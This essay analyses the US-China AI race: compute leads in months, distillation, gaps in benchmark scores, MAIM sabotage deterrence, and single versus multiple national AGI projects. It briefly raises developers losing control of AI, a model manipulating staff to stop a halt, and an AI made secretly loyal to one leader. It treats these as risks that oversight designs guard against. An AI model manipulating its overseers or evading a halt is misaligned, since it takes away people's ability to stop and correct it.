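Suppose the leader's training runs grow by a factor of $g$ each year. The rival's runs grow equally fast but are $R$ times smaller. The rival will match the leader's present runs once its own have grown by a factor of $R$, which takes:

$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

For a tenfold ratio and the fourfold yearly growth that Berg and Ho used, the lead is:

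$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4} = \frac{2.303}{1.386} \approx 1.66 \text{ years, or 20 months}$$

| Compute ratio | Lead at fourfold growth | Lead at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 months | 17 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 | 8 months | 7 months |

Whatever the ratio of American to rival compute, halving it shortens the American lead by about six months if compute grows fourfold a year, or five months if it grows fivefold, and doubling it lengthens the lead by the same amount. At Berg and Ho's price of about $45,000 per H100-equivalent, doubling the American stock at the end of 2025 would have cost about $650 billion and added six months to the lead.

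The growth rate is also uncertain, since no known training run had used more compute than Grok 4's a year after its release. If training compute only doubled each year, a tenfold advantage would equal a lead of 3.3 years. Slower growth wouldn't put the leader's models further ahead in quality, but the rival would take longer to close the same gap.

The formula assumes that the rival's methods are as far behind as its chips. In practice research results spread, and a rival training a model today can use many of today's methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of $a$ each year, and the rival has all of them, the lead falls to:

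$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (g \times a)}$$

Aschenbrenner estimates that methods improve by half an order of magnitude a year, which makes $a$ about 3.2. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold compute advantage then gives a lead of 11 months instead of 20. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, close to this range.

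ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites IFP's estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP concluded that this should produce a lead of about 13 months if China has current methods, and 24 months if it doesn't.

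### One project's chips against another's

The American lead in compute is smaller between projects than between countries. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from national shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. In the group's scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and gathers 10% of world compute in one project. American chips stay spread across companies, and the leading company has 15 to 20%. The ratio falls from five to one between countries to at most two to one between projects. The group expects China to be three to six months behind through 2028, which is what the simple formula gives for those shares.

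OpenAI, the leading American company, had a smaller share than that at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 9% of the chips sold worldwide. The table converts several comparisons into time, assuming fourfold growth. Two rows also assume that China pools two-thirds of its 2 million H100-equivalents, the same fraction as in the scenario.

| Comparison | Ratio | Lead if China's methods lag too | Lead if China has current methods |
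|---|---|---|---|
| All American chips and all Chinese chips | 7.2 | 17 months | 9 months |
| AI Futures Project's scenario | 1.5 to 2 | 4 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months |
| OpenAI and a pooled Chinese project | 1.3 | 2 months | 1 month |
| Five pooled American laboratories and a pooled Chinese project | 4.6 | 13 months | 7 months |

OpenAI was using about half its compute to serve customers, so a Chinese project with no customers could have had more compute for research. That strengthens the case for consolidation in the United States, but only if China consolidates too.

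There is little sign yet that China has centralised its compute. The American chips approved for China in 2026 were for separate companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. The National Unified Computing Power Network, which CSIS calls China's most ambitious attempt to centralise compute, had a target of 300 exaflops by 2025, equivalent to only about 75,000 H100s at CSIS's conversion rate. CSIS suspects that the modest target may be meant to mislead, and thinks China could hide large clusters among aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams.

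CSIS's own test is whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips for a frontier run. By that test, China could keep up as American clusters grow to between 300,000 and a million chips. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's weaker Ascend 910Cs, which would use more power and be harder to coordinate.

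The two readings are compatible. A Chinese project with a million H100-equivalents could compete at the frontier and still trail an American project with several million. CSIS's test shows whether China can compete at all, and the ratio roughly indicates how far behind it would be.

### Bigger runs and better models

The size of a training run is only loosely related to the quality of the model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, and Epoch AI lists its training compute estimates beside the scores.

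| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, China) | November 2025 | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 145.1 |

GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2 Thinking used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and scored 2.4 points lower, within the margin of error. Moonshot released it four months after Grok 4. The formula predicts a delay of about two years, even with current methods. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but errors in them could hardly explain a difference that large.

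A laboratory's total compute budget seems to be a better guide to whether it will stay ahead than the size of its largest training run. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), finds that laboratories use most of their compute for experiments. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho also points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. This supports giving a project many chips, though not necessarily using them all in one record-sized training run.

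### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. This is a rough guide to the national gap, since the best open models are mostly Chinese.

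Four months may be too low an estimate. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such figures vary because companies release models at irregular intervals, so the measured gap depends on whether one counts from the American model just above the Chinese score or the one just below it.

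Tests of hacking skill give similar results. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. McGuire, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, cites a joint American and British government assessment that put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind.

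Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded instead that the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. But a small percentage gap can represent a long time. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 3.5% lower on the ECI than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was released a week later, and an American model had passed Kimi's score nearly seven months before Kimi came out.

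Tests with a maximum score shrink the measured gap further. If the leader improves from 95% to 98% while the rival goes from 85% to 95%, the gap falls from ten points to three, though the rival still makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the leader. Once the leader reaches the maximum score, the test can't measure any further gains in skill.

Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. The forum post *How far behind are open models* also finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap because outside companies sometimes run the open models badly.

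Release dates also understate the American lead, because American laboratories often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate.

### Copying the leader

Many of China's gains come from following American developers closely. In distillation, as CNAS (2026) explains, a developer sends questions to one model and trains another on its answers. The second model can learn skills that the original developer may have needed a great deal of trial and error to produce. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that training after the main run took 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Copying has become more valuable as American developers have shifted compute to this later training.

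IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that China's lack of compute should put it behind. If 13 months correspond to a 16-fold ratio in compute, half that time corresponds to a fourfold ratio, so distillation helps China about as much as having four times the chips. Ho separately guessed that distillation makes training severalfold more efficient. Both estimates rely on experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

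Those experiments also show limits to copying. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test, while a copy with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, calling the effect of the campaigns Anthropic has disclosed "very mixed".

Chinese companies have tried to copy American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic estimates that new safeguards have since cut the data collected by 90 to 99%, and they may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. ChinaTalk notes that a model's hidden reasoning is easier to protect than its actions. When a model edits files and runs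 tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees each step and can train another model on it.

If IFP is right, the gap should widen when the safeguards work. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months, though he also blames export controls and immature Chinese chips. A national project could go further by not releasing its models, since a rival would have nothing to distil from a model isolated under the draft SL5 standard.

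Other ideas spread without access to a model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with much less compute. Ho doubts that such borrowing closes a tenfold gap, because American laboratories also borrow from Chinese ones, especially when those laboratories publish their models.

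China's efficiency gains are real but have been exaggerated. Early reports said DeepSeek had trained its model for $6 million. AI Futures Project cites a later estimate of $1.6 billion for the true cost, and says DeepSeek had bought many chips just before the export controls took effect.

### When AI does the research

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a lead of even six months could be decisive, because AI will speed up research so much that a few months will bring years' worth of progress. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war.

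The size of the speed-up depends on compute. AI Futures Project models a workforce of AI researchers a thousand times larger than today's, each as good as the best humans, and finds that AI progress becomes only 25 times faster, because the AI researchers have to share a fixed stock of chips for testing their ideas. Even so, a six-month lead at that speed would equal more than 12 years of AI progress at today's rate. Weapons would improve more slowly, because armies have to build and test them.

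The group uses the same result to argue that Chinese talent couldn't make up for fewer chips. It supposes that China has two to four times as many good researchers and says this would make little difference. Its own numbers imply a larger effect. If a thousandfold increase makes progress 25 times faster, and each doubling has the same proportional effect, two to four times as many researchers would make it 40 to 90% faster. A more convincing argument is that China may not have such an advantage. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 still did in 2025.

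A country with more chips could also run more automated researchers. RAND argues that with ten times China's compute, the United States could employ ten times as many AI workers, in AI research and everywhere else. On the same assumption about doublings, ten times as many automated researchers would make progress about three times faster, not counting the benefit of extra chips for experiments. The gap between the two countries' models could therefore grow even if the ratio of their compute stayed fixed.

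Ho made this argument in April 2026, when he judged the gains from AI-assisted research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". He expected that to change within a few years. His judgement is eight months old, and companies can see their own gains much better than outsiders can.

Coding is the most useful skill for automating AI research, which is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies have concentrated on coding when distilling American models. China might therefore get a capable automated researcher soon after the United States does, but it would still have fewer chips for running experiments and copies of the researcher.

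A lead in models might matter less outside research. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind the leading ones and deploying them faster in factories, robots and drones. That could succeed if AI keeps improving at an ordinary pace. But wide deployment also needs chips, so China's shortage would limit how many of those systems it could run at once.

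### Could China win on electricity?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected power to limit the largest clusters more than chips would, so he thought China could catch up by building faster. He pointed out that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also thought China could afford to use inferior chips. Manufacturing accounts for less than a fifth of an Nvidia processor's price, so even a large rise in manufacturing costs would increase the cost of a cluster by much less.

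This argument is about cost, but China's problem is that it has too few chips. Aschenbrenner himself called how many advanced chips China could make "a critical open question". Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which works out at around 970 gigawatts on average. At 1.4 kilowatts each, China's 2 million H100-equivalents would need 2.8 gigawatts, or 0.3% of that. Chips three times less efficient would still need less than 1%.

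More power plants won't help China much until it has more chips. AI Futures Project thinks China might make significant numbers of chips by the early 2030s if enforcement of the controls stays mediocre, or only by the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict. With enough chips, China could benefit from building power plants faster than a country where customers wait years for gas turbines.

### Spending the lead on safety

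Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because the leader could give up some of it for safety. For example, it could stop for six months at a dangerous point to check that its models are under control, or use much of its compute for safety research. He thinks a two-year lead would be long enough for this, but not a two-month lead.

If compute grows fourfold a year, a two-year lead requires a 16-fold compute advantage, which is about what IFP says the top American laboratories have. This assumes that China's methods are also two years old. If China has current methods, the United States would need about a 160-fold advantage. Better security could therefore add more to the safety margin than any likely increase in chips.

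A six-month pause would use up most of the lead that Epoch measures. Other precautions would use up less of it. If the leader moved half its compute to safety research, the ratio of its compute to China's would halve, and it would lose at most six months of its lead, or a little over three if China already had current methods. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1 to 2% to training costs. By the formula, a 2% increase would shorten the lead by about five days.

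ChinaTalk argues that caution may reduce the American lead even less because China depends on American models. Suppose copying these models puts Chinese laboratories six months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If American companies delay releasing new models by another six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. This argument holds for delayed releases, provided nobody steals the unreleased models. It applies less well to a pause in training, since Chinese laboratories could keep closing the gap with their own research, though more slowly as they ran out of better models to copy.

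A government may never use its lead to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to do so, and nobody had a clear answer. If a bigger lead always seems safer, officials will keep finding reasons to wait. They also may not know how large their lead is, since CSIS thinks the United States might discover major Chinese advances one or two years late.

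## How rivals might respond, and the objections to a single project

Estimates of a lead in months assume that China would respond to an American project only by building faster. A rival that expected to lose might instead try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that no superpower would stand by while another turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage (recounted in Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025).

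### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to disable any that seem close to superintelligence. If every state expects the others to carry out the threat, none attempts such a project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two motives for disabling a rival's project. A state may fear that the technology itself is dangerous, or that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

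A state carrying out these threats would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. According to *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder methods work.

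Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, because a state that strikes first expects a devastating strike in return. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that MAIM relies mainly on the threat to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than on retaliation. This is a weaker deterrent, since a state whose project is stopped may lose only a cluster and some time. Actions at the top of the escalation ladder add a heavier penalty but risk a wider war.

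The theory implies that being open about the purpose of a national AGI project is dangerous, because a government that announces a Manhattan Project for superintelligence tells its rivals what to attack. Barnett and Scher expect such a project to alarm other countries, and think China might join the race, sabotage the project, or threaten to sabotage it.

Unlike racing, MAIM would also have the benefit of slowing both sides down, and it wouldn't need a treaty or much trust to do so. Barnett and Scher therefore rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium in a world of mutual sabotage and high with a US national project, but the risk of war as high in both.

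### Seeing the project and hitting it

MAIM requires states to recognise a dangerous project in time to stop it. MIRI compares it with an earlier proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for a moratorium on frontier AI that countries would enforce by airstrike if necessary. His proposal also assumed that other countries could detect dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone built smarter-than-human AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford doubts that MAIM can meet this requirement. He argues that red lines in AI development are unclear and visibility is limited, and that states would struggle to identify an attacker or be sure of their ability to retaliate. He also finds it unclear whether Hendrycks and his co-authors are predicting MAIM or recommending it.

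Satellites can find a gigawatt data centre but can't see what the chips inside are computing. The size of a training run is a poor warning sign too, since GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. False alarms could therefore be common. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is within a year of superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 80% of such cases, and in 10% of cases where the rival is nowhere near it. The chance that an alarm is genuine is:

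$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%$$

With these invented but not unreasonable numbers, seven in ten attacks would hit a project that posed no immediate threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose making data centres more transparent, which would reduce such errors but also give spies and saboteurs useful information.

Attribution is a problem at the bottom of the escalation ladder. A training run can fail because of a bug, a faulty component or sabotage, and a laboratory that blames a bug won't feel deterred. An attacker could reveal itself to make the warning clear, but then the victim would know whom to retaliate against.

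Security can also undermine MAIM. Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM requires laboratories secure enough to keep models from terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage. That level of security is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, although the scale covers only theft. Plans for a national project aim for SL5, which could make a missile strike more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attacks alone, which it calls dangerously unstable.

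Spreading compute over many sites would protect it against missiles, and the formula for a lead in months gives an idea of how much. If compute for a project grows fourfold a year and an attacker destroys a fraction $f$ of it, the delay is:

$$D = \frac{\ln \frac{1}{1-f}}{\ln 4} \text{ years}$$

If a project had pooled all the country's chips, destroying Colossus 2, which has about 4% of American compute, would delay it by about 11 days. Delaying it by a year would require destroying three-quarters of the chips. The 86 large data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026 held 44% of the world's AI compute. Even if all of them had been American, destroying them would have set the United States back by only about eight months.

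The formula treats chips as interchangeable, which makes the defender look better off. A project that kept its best models in a few SL5 buildings could lose much more from one attack than the formula implies, and damage to the power grid could stop many sites at once. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave existing clusters intact. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

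Nobody has tested MAIM. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres show that a state will attack data centres during a war, but Iran wasn't trying to prevent superintelligence. Political scientists doubt the whole approach, and Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) presents MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about how AI will transform deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja still defend MAIM as the best option available. The incentive for sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts the doctrine, and clear rules might make sabotage less dangerous. That is a good argument for emergency communications and for building data centres far from cities, but it gives a government little reason to count on sabotage to prevent a race.

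### Does the race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises of those who want to race to superintelligence, but argue that these are reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, a country would have to get past three dangers to win the race.

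The first objection is that the project could provoke a war. A rival that saw American superintelligence coming would regard it as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack to prevent it. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could win. Rivals failing to understand the stakes would contradict the premise that governments are well informed, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. Rivals would think they could win only if the race were close, which would leave no time for caution. Preventing espionage would stop a rival from keeping up by stealing the work, but would also give it more reason to attack.

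The second danger is that the winner loses control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the danger is greater if the premise of military dominance is true. If AI improved slowly, other countries could copy it or intervene, so dominance would require a very rapid jump in ability. That jump would give safety researchers less time to adapt their methods, and a mistake would involve a system stronger than any army.

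The third danger is that an American victory could destroy the democracy the project was supposed to defend. Whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A race would make this worse, because it would require secrecy and leave little time for public debate.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table uses their numbers, with the American payoff first.

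| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The version above follows their text. Their table swaps the two mixed outcomes and, read in the usual order, would make holding back the better choice in every case.

If $p$ is the chance that China holds back, then holding back is worth $10p$ to the United States and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, or $1+p$. Holding back is better when:

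$$10p > 1 + p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{1}{9} \approx 11\%$$

This supports their claim that inspections could be far from perfect. But another example in the same paper sets a much stricter standard. In it, a hypothetical US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The government considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Whether weak inspections would be enough therefore depends on the payoffs, which nobody knows.

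The result depends most on the value of winning alone, which Katzke and Futerman set at 2 because they think the three dangers would spoil most victories. Suppose instead that a clean victory is worth 20 and a spoiled one nothing. Racing while China holds back is then worth more than mutual restraint if the chance of a clean victory is above 50%, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that gave itself an 80% chance of avoiding each danger would have a 51% chance of avoiding all three, which is just enough to favor racing. So optimistic officials could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. They would have to be optimistic about war, control and domestic politics together, though, and plans for a national project usually cover chips in much more detail than any of these.

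The argument also doesn't apply to every plan. Katzke and Futerman distinguish superintelligence from AGI, which might help a country mainly by spreading through its economy. Someone can want a national project to protect model weights, or as insurance against a surprise, without believing in a sudden military victory. They should be able to accept limits on superintelligence if China does too.

Checking those limits is harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They cite arms control research finding that treaties work best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't deeply integrated into the rest of society. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the largest data centres. But in 2026 the largest data centres also serve ordinary customers, and the same chips can be used for those customers or for a superintelligence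 project. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether monitoring a nearby power grid could reveal a training run. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that distributed training or more efficient methods would make control harder.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

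### One project or several?

A government could reject a race and still want all AGI development in one place, or it could race with several companies. The research organisation Forethought considers the number of projects separately in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concludes that merging them is probably harmful because doing so concentrates power, but stresses that it is very unsure.

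Merging American laboratories would end most of the competition between them, which can lead companies to neglect safety. Forethought thinks the safety gain might be modest, because regulation could restrain competing companies, and competition also encourages them to expose one another's mistakes and publish safety research.

A single project's effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooled compute would increase the American lead and allow more time for caution later. But bureaucracy could slow the project, China might pool its own compute in response, and pausing a project created to beat China would be politically difficult. By Katzke and Futerman's argument, a longer lead also gives the rival more reason to attack, even though it gives the leader more room to slow down. The longer lead helps only if the rival believes the leader will use the time for safety, and a secret military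 project would struggle to convince anyone of that.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government expertise. It would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought expects a merger to make theft harder but thieves more determined. It finds the net effect unclear against China, but expects security against weaker thieves to improve. It thinks the government could secure several projects, although it admits that its authors are not security experts. This view seems optimistic in the near term, because there is a shortage of suitable buildings, chips and vetted staff for even one SL5 site.

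Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. With several projects, companies must sell access to good models to survive, so other people and businesses also gain from AI. A single project could keep its best models to itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as making the AI secretly loyal to one leader. The project would also be closer to the president, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

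Designers could write protections into the project's rules, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought replies that such rules are policies, which a powerful project could ignore or reverse more easily than it could end competition.

Barnett and Scher are less convinced that several projects would spread power. They expect great economic inequality even with many developers, and note that someone could still seize power through means such as extortion. Forethought's argument only requires that competition make a coup less likely, which seems right. But its overall conclusion also depends on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, while Barnett and Scher consider such a catastrophe the default outcome. Someone who agrees with them would accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for a better chance of stopping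 AI development.

Forethought also disputes Aschenbrenner's claim that a merger is inevitable, which he uses to argue for an early start. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if revenue is more than twice the cost of one project. So far, the American market has supported at least five frontier developers. A government worried about security can also use contracts instead of a merger.

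To stop one company from pulling too far ahead, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips, so on the earlier assumptions a tenfold gap would limit the leader's advantage over domestic rivals to about 11 months. The rule might not help China much, since most estimates already put Chinese models less than 11 months behind. However, it would give more people, including terrorists, access to the weights of recent models.

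Governments could also run a project jointly, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines. This would spread power among governments, though not necessarily to anyone outside them.

### A project that can stop

The best argument for a single project is that a government could halt it with one decision, whereas competing companies have to worry that others will carry on if they stop. Barnett and Scher also suggest that a project that found its own work too dangerous could turn to designing the technology needed to enforce an international halt.

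They still oppose starting one. They list seven ways it could fail:

- The United States loses its lead.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
- Another country starts a war or sabotages the project.
- Chips or methods turn out to be inadequate.
- Developers lose control of the AI.
- The AI doesn't provide a decisive advantage.
- Someone abuses the power it brings, or politicians refuse to use it.

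Any one of these seven would prevent the project from reaching its goals. If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding them all.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, takes no position on whether to centralise, but describes how such a project could keep the ability to stop. The proposal is based on car factories where any worker can stop the production line. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, who would carry out the order. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

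On the earlier figures, a gigawatt cluster costs roughly $9 billion a year, so an unnecessary one-hour pause would waste about $1 million, a small sum for such a project. Sabotage by an insider is a more serious concern, so Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for longer pauses.

Each new model would also have to pass checkpoints before and after the main training run, before the project's own staff use it, and before it gets access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. A board of civilian technical experts would decide by supermajority. Congress would give the board binding authority, which the committee that advised on the atomic bomb in 1945 lacked. A separate team would estimate the risks so that the people managing those risks couldn't play them down.

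Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses to be necessary because she thinks nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models before they are ready to train. This makes the proposal much more demanding than it looks. A board that followed the rules might stop the project for years, while officials who had justified the project as a race would press for an exception.

A single project would remove the pressure from domestic competitors, but not from China. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a division that tracks foreign progress and plans for diplomacy, and a separate effort to develop ways of verifying an international agreement. The verification effort could be based at a national laboratory such as Sandia and work with other countries, because it wouldn't need access to the project's models. It would be worth funding even without a national project.

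### Racing and talking in 2026

Leaders of several laboratories called for a slower pace in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

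Altman's promise is a small example of the competition on safety that Forethought hoped for. It is weak evidence that competing companies can slow down together, because outside evaluators don't necessarily cause delays. Zuckerberg's response shows how one large developer could make the others reluctant to wait, which supports the case for regulation as much as the case for a single project.

American officials have mostly talked about winning. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has stressed the risk of not being first. These statements don't show whether the countries face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that would gladly hold back but expected China to race would talk the same way as one that wanted to dominate.

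Washington and Beijing have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

The incident channel could help with attribution and false alarms. If a cluster failed or an AI system attacked a foreign network, one government could ask the other what had happened before deciding whether to retaliate. The announced arrangements don't limit compute or provide for inspections, so they give neither side the assurance that Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on. Less than two months after the announcement, the United States extended its chip controls to rented computing, and China promised countermeasures.
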